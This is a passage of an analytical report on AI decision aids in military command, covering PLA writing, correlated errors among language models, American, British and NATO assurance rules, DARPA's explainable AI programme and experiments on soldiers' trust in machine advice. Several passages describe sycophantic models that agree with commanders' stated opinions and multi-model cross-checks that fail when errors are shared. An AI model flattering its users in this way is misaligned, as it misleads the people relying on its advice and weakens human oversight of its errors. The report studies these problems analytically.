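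Rank also makes honest review harder. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) argues that subordinates in Beijing's system already filter intelligence to suit their leaders. A staff officer who checks a model's advice to a general may therefore be rewarded for agreeing with the general, as the model was in training. If, for example, the model objects to 20 percent of the general's errors and the officer passes on half of those objections, the general will hear about only one error in ten. It would be better to give the officer the evidence without the general's opinion.

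### Whether a second model would catch the error

PLA Daily also called for several models to check one another as a standard procedure. This works well if their errors are independent. Two independent models that are each right 80 percent of the time will both be wrong in only 4 percent of cases. If both agree with a commander who is 70 percent sure, she can be 97 percent sure.

But suppose that whenever the first model is wrong, the second is wrong half the time. Each is still right 80 percent of the time, but both are now wrong in 10 percent of cases, and their agreement justifies only 94 percent confidence, compared with 90 percent for one model alone. If the second model always repeats the first, its agreement adds no confidence.

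Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that the models tend to make the same mistakes. In one set of test results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design had more errors in common. Larger and more accurate models also made highly correlated errors, even when their designs and developers differed, so buying the two best models may not provide much of a second opinion.

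Chinese models could share errors because their developers draw on much of the same public text. A military supplier may also adapt two models with the same manuals and exercise reports, so both may learn the same bias from scripted exercises. Political training can add another shared bias. Colville reports evidence that Alibaba's models lean towards "positive messaging" about China when they answer foreign audiences, though this doesn't show how a model adapted for the PLA would answer an officer. If two models both played down Chinese weaknesses, a commander couldn't use one to correct the other's estimate of how a battle would go.

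Sycophancy can lead even unrelated models to make the same error. If the commander enters "I am sure they are heading for the port" into three models, all three may agree because she stated her opinion. Staff who want an independent check need to leave that opinion out of the question and, where possible, give the second model different evidence. A patrol boat's report is usually a better check on a radar-based judgment than another model reading the same radar data.

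Before a unit relies on two models, engineers can measure how independent their errors are. They could give both models 500 past questions with known answers and count the questions that both get wrong. If each model gets 100 wrong and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 20. If both are wrong on 60, the pair offers much less protection than their separate scores suggest. The wargames against an opponent that PLA Daily recommends could provide another check, especially if the opponent is a person who has not seen the model's assessment.

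### American and allied warnings

Kwik made much the same case a year earlier in *Digital Yes-Men* (2025), a study of sycophancy in military decision aids. The Asser Institute, the Dutch research institute where he works, notes that the Dutch army is developing its own language model, DefGPT, to help operators in wartime. Kwik recommends better design and better user training, and PLA Daily's proposals resemble his. Its writers may have read him, since Chinese writing on military AI often borrows from foreign work, but most people would also think of these remedies first.

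The Pentagon is adopting similar software. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026) describe plans to put commercial models such as xAI's Grok on classified and unclassified networks. Small Wars Journal's *Corporate AI as the Military's Weakest Link* (2026) argues that the American military already treats generative models as routine infrastructure even though they are fragile and risky.

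Other American critics worry more about the users. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) cites research suggesting that language models can weaken human thinking and communication, and argues that the debate over autonomous weapons hides this danger. Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026) predicts that the Pentagon's new AI platform will make the best personnel better and the worst worse. A flattering model would help widen that gap because it tends to agree with its users, which makes it most accurate for the officers who are most often right.

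In Australia, Guthrie warns on an army website that staff who only supervise and approve AI output could turn the defence force into an organisation of "validators rather than thinkers". He wants the military to train people in rigorous reasoning and to protect that reasoning as it would protect its troops. Such training is also relevant to sycophancy, because a planner who has worked through the air-raid problem herself can compare her answer with the model's. The comparison is most useful if she doesn't reveal her answer until the model has given its own.

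## American and allied programmes for explainable and dependable military AI

A planner who has worked through a problem before reading the model's answer still has to decide how much weight to give it. It would help to know why the system gave that answer and how often it has been right in similar conditions. American researchers spent four years on ways for AI systems to explain their answers, while American, British and NATO rules deal mainly with evidence of reliability. Since 2025 the Pentagon has also treated slow testing as a danger in itself.

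### Reasons for one answer, evidence about many

Explainability concerns one output, such as the label "bomber" on track 7. Assurance is evidence from testing, analysis and monitoring that a system will work as intended in stated conditions, so it concerns a class of outputs.

Suppose the air-defence headquarters has two programs for labelling tracks. One is a neural network that nobody can explain, but it has assurance because independent testers have flown 1,000 aircraft and decoys past its radar, half of them under jamming, and it labelled 980 correctly. The other labels any contact slower than 150 metres a second as a drone. Any officer can explain that rule, but it has no assurance because nobody has tested it, and a bomber crew could beat it by slowing down.

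The commander can expect about one in 50 of the network's labels to be wrong, but she doesn't know which. If she uses the rule instead, she knows exactly why it labelled track 7 a "drone" and can ask the patrol boat to check, but she can't say how often the rule fails. If the enemy has a new decoy tonight, the network's 98 percent accuracy figure is of little use to her, and an explanation may be the only sign of the change on her screen.

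Engineers can reduce this problem by writing down exactly what their evidence supports. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which covers American defence systems, bases this work on "assurance claims". One claim for the network might be that it labels at least 95 percent of aircraft correctly under three known kinds of jamming. The engineers would attach the test reports, the origin of the training data and the results of cybersecurity tests. They would also have to keep the claim up to date after fielding, since a software update or a new threat can make it false.

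### DARPA's explainable AI programme, 2017 to 2021

DARPA conceived its explainable AI programme, XAI, in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues that the programme's managers helped write, gives the goal as enabling users to understand, trust and manage AI systems better. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, refers to "appropriately trusted" systems, which is a more useful aim because it includes trusting a poor system less.

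In the programme update *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2017) wrote that users want to know why a system did one thing and not another, when it succeeds or fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. An explanation can answer only some of these questions. A heat map may show why a decision aid labelled one track a bomber, but users need a record of the aid's failures to learn when it fails.

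*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) presented prospective researchers with a plan covering explainable models, the interface that presents the explanation, and the psychology of explanation. To make models explainable, some teams altered neural networks so that their internal features matched things people can name. Others built models with a readable structure, such as a diagram of causes. A third group left the network unchanged and fitted a simpler model to its behaviour, as LIME does. A separate team reviewed psychological theories of explanation to help decide how to judge the results.

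DARPA set problems in data analysis, such as searching a mass of images and video for items of interest, and in autonomy, such as directing autonomous vehicles on a series of missions. The evaluation plan compared people who received full explanations, partial explanations or none, and people who used a conventional system without explanations. Including the conventional system was important because redesigning a network to make it explainable could make it less accurate, and comparing the redesigned network with and without its explanations would not reveal that loss.

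About 12,700 people took part in the user studies, most without a researcher guiding them. The managers concluded that people prefer answers with explanations, but that explanations improve their work only if the task is hard enough that they need help. Explanations can make performance worse if they take too much effort to read. Explanations help most when the system is wrong and in unusual cases.

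In the air-raid example, an explanation would add little for a track on which three sensors agree. It would be worth reading for a contact with a bomber's radar echo but a drone's speed, though something would first have to draw the commander's attention to that contact.

The finding about wrong answers is encouraging because commanders most need help when the aid is wrong, but it may not carry over fully to a headquarters. If a fifth of the answers in an experiment are wrong, participants soon learn to look for errors. An officer whose aid errs on one track in 50 may have stopped looking, and may not read the explanation at all. Most participants were also not soldiers under pressure, whose behaviour the next section covers.

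### American principles and the weapons directive

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles, which say that its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, reprints them. "Traceable", the principle closest to explainability, means that the relevant staff understand the technology well enough and can audit its methods and data. "Reliable", the closest to assurance, means that AI has well-defined uses and is tested within those uses throughout its life. The principles cover all the Pentagon's AI, including aids that rank plans. But they set no minimum standard, so each office can largely decide how much understanding is enough.

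The directive itself is much stricter. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The technology and data must be explainable to the people who work with them. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding.

However, the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. It therefore doesn't cover an aid that ranks one plan above another, even if the commander's choice between them decides where 40 missiles go. Nor does it cover a track-labelling network that only feeds a screen at headquarters. If engineers built the same network into a missile battery to pick out targets for the operator, the directive would apply and would require tests. The network would still not need the senior review, because the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which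 engage only targets that an operator has selected.

This limit makes some sense. The directive is meant to prevent machines from attacking unintended targets, and with a decision aid, a person must act on the advice before a weapon is used, although that person may not have time to check it.

Under the directive, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves operational test plans for major weapons programmes and any others the director oversees, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) issues guidance on testing AI. A December 2024 Pentagon manual on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems can cover command software as well as weapons. Still, a small aid bought for one headquarters may never come under the director's oversight, in which case the service that bought it would also be the one to test it.

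### Britain names decision aids, and NATO leaves checking to its members

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers decision aids. Its examples include software that develops courses of action, allocates tasks, suggests tactics or plans logistics. Ministry staff have to follow instructions worded with "must", while those worded with "should" are good practice.

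The ministry accepts that nobody may be able to explain a neural network's individual decisions in terms people understand, and says that "the effectiveness and performance of these systems" are what matter. It therefore relies on testing to show the overall risk of using a system. Users still need to understand a system well enough to do their jobs, but designers and operators need different explanations.

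Several of the "must" requirements would address weaknesses described earlier in Chinese writing. Developers must define the conditions the AI is meant to operate in and show that it meets performance targets there, with greater confidence where a failure could do more harm. They must keep separate data for training, for their own tests and for verification by another team, so the engineer who tuned the air-raid aid could not test it on the same recordings. They must also define how the system should respond to reasonably foreseeable inputs that it was not designed for.

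The instruction most useful to a commander is a recommendation, not a requirement, that staff identify other sources of the same information where AI advises an operator. For the air-defence headquarters, that might be the patrol boat or a second radar.

The level of approval depends on the risk that remains after safeguards. The part of the ministry that runs the system can approve minor and moderate risks, while major risks go to a defence-wide body. Severe and critical risks go to the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's top officials, or in exceptional cases to ministers. Each main part of the ministry must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board must provide an annual statement backed by auditable evidence. The ministry thus mostly checks itself, and an independent ethics check on large projects is recommended but not required.

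Putting this into practice is difficult. A cover note calls JSP 936 an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Burges Salmon, a law firm, describes a Defence AI Centre handbook that shows suppliers what evidence the ministry expects. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) reviews the requirements one by one to identify problems in applying them. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out that a model can pass its tests and fail six months later because the enemy or the data have changed. JSP 936 requires monitoring "at an appropriate rate", but CSIS finds that this has not yet led to concrete contract terms.

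NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The British Ministry of Defence describes its principles as closely aligned with them. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was also working on a certification standard for responsible AI when JSP 936 came out. The allies have made a political commitment to the principles, but no NATO inspector can stop a national headquarters from using an untested decision aid.

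| Rule | Does it cover an aid that only ranks plans? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI principles, 2020 | Yes, in general terms | Mainly the office that buys or uses the aid |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | No, unless the aid is part of a weapon system | Senior officials and test offices, for weapons |
| JSP 936, 2024 | Yes, explicitly | The ministry, at a level that depends on the risk |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Yes, as a political commitment | Each member state |

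### What has changed at the Pentagon since 2025

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 staff to 46, not counting contractors. In August the Pentagon moved CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering. Since then its priorities have shifted towards speed.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's new name. His central judgment is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. One project, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to strikes.

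The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas in which officials must remove "blockers". The under secretary for research and engineering is to set up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that such barriers now count as "operational risks". Under Directive 3000.09, the same under secretary oversees standards for developmental testing of autonomous weapons, and so is responsible for both setting some of the tests and removing obstacles to fielding. The board cannot waive tests required by law, but its authority could extend to those required only by the directive.

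The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, restored some emphasis on evidence. It makes assurance one of four pillars of national security AI, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. Agencies must test their AI rigorously and ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum also orders common test methods within 120 days and a plan that includes a test range for national security AI. It applies to all AI in national security agencies, so it covers decision aids as well as weapons. It doesn't mention explainability. The nearest term, controllability, means that people can monitor and correct a system, which they could do without knowing why it gave a particular answer.

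The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. That period ended in September, and there is no clear public sign of a new version. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued in July for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. New definitions could affect decision aids if they moved the line between advising an operator and selecting a target.

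A new Pentagon software instruction took effect on 8 September. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, it covers software of any value throughout its life and links operational evaluations to the automated systems that build and deliver updates. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* adds that people must review AI-generated changes to code that affects safety or security. Teams must also record which models they used to write or test software. These rules could prevent faults in a decision aid's code, but they would not show whether it ranks plans well.

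Annett and Giordano note that both congressional armed services committees included teams to oversee and assess AI models in their versions of the 2026 defence bill. For autonomous systems, buying and testing may move closer together. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a 30 September plan for a new command and for faster testing and fielding. A separate Senate proposal would give a robotics command authority over its own operational tests.

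### New terms for suppliers

The January strategy ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. It also told the department to use models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. The June memorandum added that no company may be able, without the government's knowledge and approval, to disable, degrade or materially modify a system that American forces depend on. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

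The ban on unapproved changes is good for assurance, because a headquarters might otherwise rely on tests of a model that the supplier had since replaced. The "any lawful use" clause is less welcome, because it stops suppliers from forbidding lawful uses, many of which are unsafe. Under its old terms, a company that had tested its model only for summarising reports could forbid an army to use it for identifying targets. Under the new clause, the army would have to impose that limit itself.

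### The argument over speed

One argument for fielding sooner is that an imperfect new aid may be better than what a headquarters uses now. Suppose officers without an aid choose the better of two plans 70 percent of the time. A new aid would probably raise that to 85 percent, but has a one in ten chance of containing a hidden flaw that would lower the rate to 40 percent. The expected rate with the aid is 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 40 = 80.5 percent, so on average a commander would do better to use it now than to wait for more tests. Officers who use it would also find faults that testers had not thought of. Test results also become less useful during a delay, because the threat may have changed since the tests were run.

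But averaging assumes that the flaw appears by chance, and in war an enemy will look for it. If every headquarters uses the same model, they may all fail at the same time, whereas officers working alone would make different mistakes. Users' feedback in peacetime also has a gap, because it comes from offices and exercises, where nobody is using the tricks that the enemy has saved for a war.

Replacing models every month makes testing even harder. At ten realistic trials a day, the 300 clean trials mentioned earlier would alone take a month, and by then the next model is due. The team can rerun stored tests on each new model in a few hours, but those tests cover only known conditions.

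Replacing a model with a more accurate one can make the team of people and software perform worse. Suppose the old model labels 900 of 1,000 tracks correctly and the new one labels 930 correctly. The new model may have corrected 70 of the old errors and introduced 40 new ones. Staff who had learned which aircraft the old model confused would be unprepared for the new errors.

Fast fielding makes most sense where users can quickly see errors and repair the damage, as with software that summarises maintenance reports. An air-defence aid might go first to exercises, then to headquarters where staff compare it with their own judgment, and only later to a commander who has four minutes to decide. Fast fielding also affects America's allies. Under JSP 936, a British officer must be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy before the Ministry of Defence uses it. If faster fielding means the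 Pentagon supplies less evidence, Britain will have to do more of its own testing or go without the systems.

### Zeng Zilin's American sources

Chinese writers also draw on American programmes, as Zeng Zilin did in a 2020 study of American military AI in *National Defense Technology*. Five of Bresnick's 20 examples come from that study.

Before 2020, American defence officials had raised the same worries as Zeng about opacity, robustness, altered inputs and scarce training examples. In a 2017 presentation, Gunning described machine-learning models as opaque and difficult for people to understand. In 2018 DARPA began a programme on learning from fewer labelled examples, and in 2019 it announced GARD, its work on deceptive inputs. The public summary of the Pentagon's AI strategy that year promised research into making AI more robust. The link to Zeng's worries is probably strongest for opacity,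 because XAI was a prominent military programme on that subject. JSP 936 and the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 came too late to influence Zeng.

Zeng could have taken these worries from American documents, but the dates alone do not prove it. Researchers around the world had been writing about adversarial examples since about 2014, and a Chinese specialist could also have encountered the problem in a laboratory. Tracing each worry to its source would require checking Zeng's footnotes.

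If all five examples do repeat American concerns, a quarter of the examples in Bresnick's table originally described American problems, which makes them even weaker evidence about PLA equipment. They still have some value as evidence, because neural networks are equally opaque in both countries and Zeng chose which American concerns to repeat. A complaint about paper gunnery records at a Chinese naval academy is better evidence of a Chinese problem because it could not have come from an American document.

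The American example has changed. A Chinese author writing the same kind of article today could cite the January strategy to argue for fielding AI faster, or the cuts to the test office as a warning.

### China's published rules

As far as open sources show, China has published no test standard for military decision aids and no binding rule on them comparable to JSP 936. China's 2021 paper to the United Nations on military AI set out a diplomatic position and gave no testing requirements. Its 2023 rules on generative AI are binding but cover only services offered to the public, so they do not apply to an internal PLA command system.

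The closest Chinese counterpart is a Central Military Commission regulation on testing military equipment, which took effect in February 2022 and binds the PLA. According to the official announcement, it covers performance tests, operational tests and assessment of equipment in service, and takes account of the trend towards intelligent equipment. But the announcement contained no test methods or pass marks for AI, and no explanation of how to test a decision aid that recommends plans.

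The PLA may well have more detailed rules that it doesn't publish. China's national military standards (GJB) cover matters such as software quality, and many are not public. Even Britain removed references to internal policies from the public version of JSP 936. Xu Chenhua's 2020 complaint that standards for intelligent weapons were at an early stage suggests a gap at the time, but it is six years old and concerns weapons rather than decision aids.

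The United States also differs less from China than it first appears. The Pentagon has published much more about principles and testing, but its strictest public rule on autonomy does not cover decision aids, and its common test methods for national security AI were not due until this autumn. Britain is the clearest exception. If a PLA tender required command software to pass a numbered AI test standard, that would be good evidence that China has such a standard, even if the standard stayed secret.

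## What experiments show about soldiers' trust in AI advice

Even an aid that passes every test improves decisions only if officers accept its good advice and reject its bad advice. PLA writers have worried about both too little trust and too much, citing units that leave new equipment in storage and commanders who believe a flattering language model. In experiments with soldiers and officer cadets, Israeli participants trusted a machine less than human analysts, American participants seldom followed a machine's wrong advice, and Australian participants seem to have ignored the machine's advice.

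### A replica targeting aid in Israel

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross published *Black Box Warfare* in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. They rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision aid for military targeting. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel judged simulated strikes using intelligence from either the aid or human analysts. According to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the project examined whether participants would defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer people because of AI's limitations and doubts about who is accountable for its errors.

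The abstract of one study, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion. Soldiers preferred human advice to AI advice, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage (incidental harm to civilians and their property). This preference weakened when the researchers added "explainable AI" features. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information eliminated the preference and that the team found no automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary gives the size of the preference.

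The explanations were apparently simple. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's site, the scenarios in the second experiment showed three points of source data. These are more like an analyst's footnotes than the heat maps in the Chinese air-defence design. An officer can see the evidence behind a recommendation, and may be able to check it, but can't see how the model weighted it.

Comparing soldiers' trust in human analysts and in an AI aid can show which they prefer, but judging whether they trust either correctly requires knowing which strikes are justified. A preference for analysts is therefore not necessarily a mistake. Suppose soldiers approve 70 of 100 strikes when analysts supply the intelligence and 60 when the aid does. They are too cautious with both sources if 80 of the strikes are justified, and trust both too much if only 40 are. Similarly, explanations could close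 the gap by making soldiers approve more of the aid's strikes or fewer of the analysts'.

The same reader reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, some of the variation in approvals had little to do with the aid, and better explanations of its output would not remove that variation.

### What a simulated strike leaves out

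In an experiment, nobody dies and no superior is waiting for the answer. Participants also know that researchers are watching, which may make them more careful. The number of decisions may be the greatest difference between experiments and war. According to another comment on Schneier's site, the paper notes that Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly recommended people as targets in Gaza, identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 6,200 hours, or 770 eight-hour shifts, while spending 20 seconds on each would take 26 shifts. An officer with that many targets to review might approve recommendations even from a system he distrusts.

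Accounts differ on whether Israeli officers did so. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) cites newspaper sources who alleged that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target and served as a rubber stamp. Fortune (2024) could not verify these unnamed sources' accounts. It also reported the Israeli military's response, which was that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that the military did not use AI to identify terrorists. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. So Lavender doesn't refute the Israeli experiments, but it shows why results from a few simulated strikes may not hold for a staff that processes thousands.

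### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they had ten more in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to look. They gave an answer, usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

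As Horowitz and Kahn expected, trust followed a curve as people's AI background (knowledge, familiarity and experience) increased. People with the least background were slightly averse to the algorithm, those with a little more relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. This resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. If soldiers behave the same way, a one-day AI course might make the problem worse by moving them from suspicion to overconfidence. However, only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions in the AI quiz correctly, so the study provides little evidence about real experts.

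Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice on the easier aircraft, the cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of switching to the wrong answer, compared with 18.2 percent for the civilians.

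Part of this difference may be skill at recognising aircraft. In practice, the cadets got 77 percent right and the civilians 52 percent, barely better than chance. A person who cannot tell the aircraft apart has good reason to follow an adviser, even one that turns out to be wrong. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and the difference remained, but five practice rounds measure skill only crudely.

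Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 percent of trials for cadets and 45.1 percent for civilians. Judging by the trial counts, these figures seem to include people who already agreed with the advice and so had nothing to change. The cadets had 516 easier trials with AI advice. The advice was right in about 258 of them, and the study counted 229 as aversion. If the cadets' first answers were right as often as in practice, they already agreed with the correct advice in about 199 trials. That leaves about 59 trials in which they could have rejected it, and they did so in about 30. The same calculation for the civilians gives about 304 rejections in 382 trials. By this rough estimate, the cadets rejected good advice about half the time and the civilians about 80 percent of the time, so the cadets may have done better on both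 kinds of error. However, practice had no time limit, so first answers in the main task were probably less accurate, and the real difference could be smaller.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Considering evidence of testing is sensible, but in this experiment the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the untested one. The cadets had no way to check the claim, so a false claim from a supplier might have influenced them just as much.

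Other differences between the groups also make it hard to attribute the results to the cadets' education. The civilians took part in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar, and came from nine countries. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### Australian cadets and labels on a screen

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each trainee played the gunner of a remote weapon in 12 short videos and decided whether to shoot a stranger approaching friendly troops. Some videos carried correct or incorrect labels like those produced by image-recognition software. The rules allowed trainees to shoot only after positively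 identifying hostile intent.

The labels made no statistically significant difference, although correct ones could have helped a lot. In one series of clearer videos, the published coefficients imply that the cadets decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the stranger held a rifle, but only about 29 percent of the time when the stranger held a camera, which means they usually shot the person with the camera. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes more than the software. The researchers had also told the cadets that the labels could be wrong.

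The experiment had 81 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. In the rifle-and-camera series, the margin of error allows for an effect of about ten percentage points on an evenly balanced decision. The result also applies poorly to the air-defence headquarters, where the commander cannot see the bombers herself and must rely on reports from her sensors and staff.

### Why some studies find too much trust and others too little

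The studies differed in how easily people could check the advice for themselves. The Australians could see the stranger, and the Americans could compare the easier aircraft with a guide, so they had less need of advice than a soldier who reads a target recommendation and usually cannot inspect the target. The Israeli study also compared trust in a machine with trust in people, while the American study compared people's answers with the correct ones. Both findings could hold for the same officer, who might trust AI less than a human analyst and still follow too much of its bad advice.

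The stakes also affect whether people follow AI advice. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful actions more severely than equally harmful failures to act. Someone who doubts a recommended strike can refuse it and feel safe, particularly if many civilians might die. In air defence, refusing is also risky because the bombers may get through. The Israeli finding may therefore be a better guide to caution about attacking than to how a commander would respond to a raid four minutes away.

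Both kinds of error have occurred in air defence. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. In 2003 failures in Patriot missile batteries' automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn add that the organisations using Patriot habitually relied on its automatic settings.

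Time pressure generally increases reliance on automation because checking takes time, according to earlier research that Horowitz and Kahn review. But it doesn't always make officials accept AI advice. Hill and Blair cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study of a simulated Taiwan crisis in which leaders hesitated over AI recommendations and slowed down to question the system's logic, though they had more time than a gunner with ten seconds to decide.

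A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. Half of the advice in the aircraft task was wrong, which may have kept the cadets alert.

### Chinese officers and pilots

None of these experiments tested Chinese officers or pilots. The Chinese participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study were urban civilians. Accounts of the "digital chief of staff" trial report the system's speed, but not whether officers would have followed its advice or noticed its mistakes. Experiments on trust would most likely appear in Chinese journals of psychology, ergonomics and aviation medicine. Those journals were not searched for this comparison, so such experiments may well exist.

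Foreign results are a poor substitute for Chinese ones. An Israeli reservist, a West Point cadet and a PLA battalion commander differ in combat experience, in knowledge of AI and in the consequences they face if they overrule a machine and are wrong. A Chinese experiment could vary those consequences by telling half the officers that a superior will see every recommendation they reject.

### When an explanation improves decisions

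An explanation that makes officers accept more advice may simply be persuasive. To find out whether it helps, researchers need to give officers both sound and unsound recommendations, with and without the explanation. In this invented experiment, officers judge 100 sound and 100 unsound recommendations with each display:

| Display | Sound advice accepted | Unsound advice accepted | All advice accepted | Correct decisions out of 200 |
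|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 40 | 50% | 120 |
| Persuasive explanation | 80 | 60 | 70% | 120 |
| Misleading explanation | 75 | 65 | 70% | 110 |
| Useful explanation | 80 | 30 | 55% | 150 |

A correct decision means accepting sound advice or rejecting unsound advice. The persuasive explanation raises acceptance of both sound and unsound advice by 20 points but does not improve decisions overall. A researcher who measured only acceptance would rate the persuasive explanation, and even the misleading one, above the useful one.

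The persuasive explanation can also raise the number of correct decisions if most of the advice is sound. Suppose the aid is right in 160 of 200 cases. Officers would make 144 correct decisions with the persuasive explanation and 120 without one. But they would make 160 if they accepted all the advice, so the improvement comes from the quality of the aid, and an order to follow it more often would work at least as well.

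The cost of each error matters as well. Let *p* be the share of sound advice, and let *c* be the harm from accepting unsound advice divided by the harm from rejecting sound advice. An explanation reduces the total harm if

*p* × (rise in acceptance of sound advice) > (1 − *p*) × *c* × (rise in acceptance of unsound advice)

For the persuasive explanation with *p* at 0.8, the left side is 0.8 × 20 = 16. If accepting unsound advice is three times as harmful, the right side is 0.2 × 3 × 20 = 12, so the explanation helps a little. If it is five times as harmful, the right side is 20 and the explanation does more harm than good. The useful explanation passes however harmful it is to accept unsound advice, because it makes that acceptance less likely.

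By this test, the Israeli result is encouraging but incomplete. Either a persuasive display or a useful one could produce a smaller gap between human and machine sources. According to the abstract, explanations promoted "more thoughtful evaluations", which suggests a real benefit, but thoughtful officers can still approve a bad strike. The managers of DARPA's explainable AI programme found that explanations help most when the system is wrong, as a useful display should.

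### Whether commanders need explanations at all

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations mainly help the engineers who design a system and repair its faults. Soldiers have too little time to read a detailed explanation, and a short one may leave out the reason for an error. Wood describes two nearly identical heat maps for one photograph of a dog, which supposedly showed why the software identified a husky in one case and a flute in the other. Explanations might also lead an army to believe that anyone who can read them can operate any system with little training.

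Wood would instead pair each system with a handler who trains with it from the start, as armies do with combat dogs. A handler cannot know what the dog is thinking but learns when it will behave unpredictably. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, but doubts that describing them in writing would help a stranger much. The air-defence aid's handler would be an officer who had watched it through hundreds of exercises and knew that it becomes erratic in heavy rain.

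A dog remains the same animal, but the Pentagon's push for the newest commercial models could make handlers get to know a new system every few months. Familiarity also comes from what a handler has already seen, so it would not prepare her for a new decoy. Even an imperfect explanation might help her spot one.

Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, think the best advice from future AI may be impossible to explain. They argue that the more original a machine's strategy is, the harder commanders will find it to understand. Their examples include a move by AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake, and Ulysses Grant's 1863 march on Vicksburg, which left his supply lines behind and which his subordinate William Sherman expected to fail. An explanation simple enough for a commander might be a comforting story that has little to do with the actual calculation. A commander who insists on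 understanding every plan could lose to an enemy who does not.

One proposal for building trust is to compare the recommendations of several independently developed AIs. If the systems agree, the recommendation goes forward, and if they disagree, people investigate. The procedure is based on artillery practice, where crews fire only when independent calculations of the aim match.

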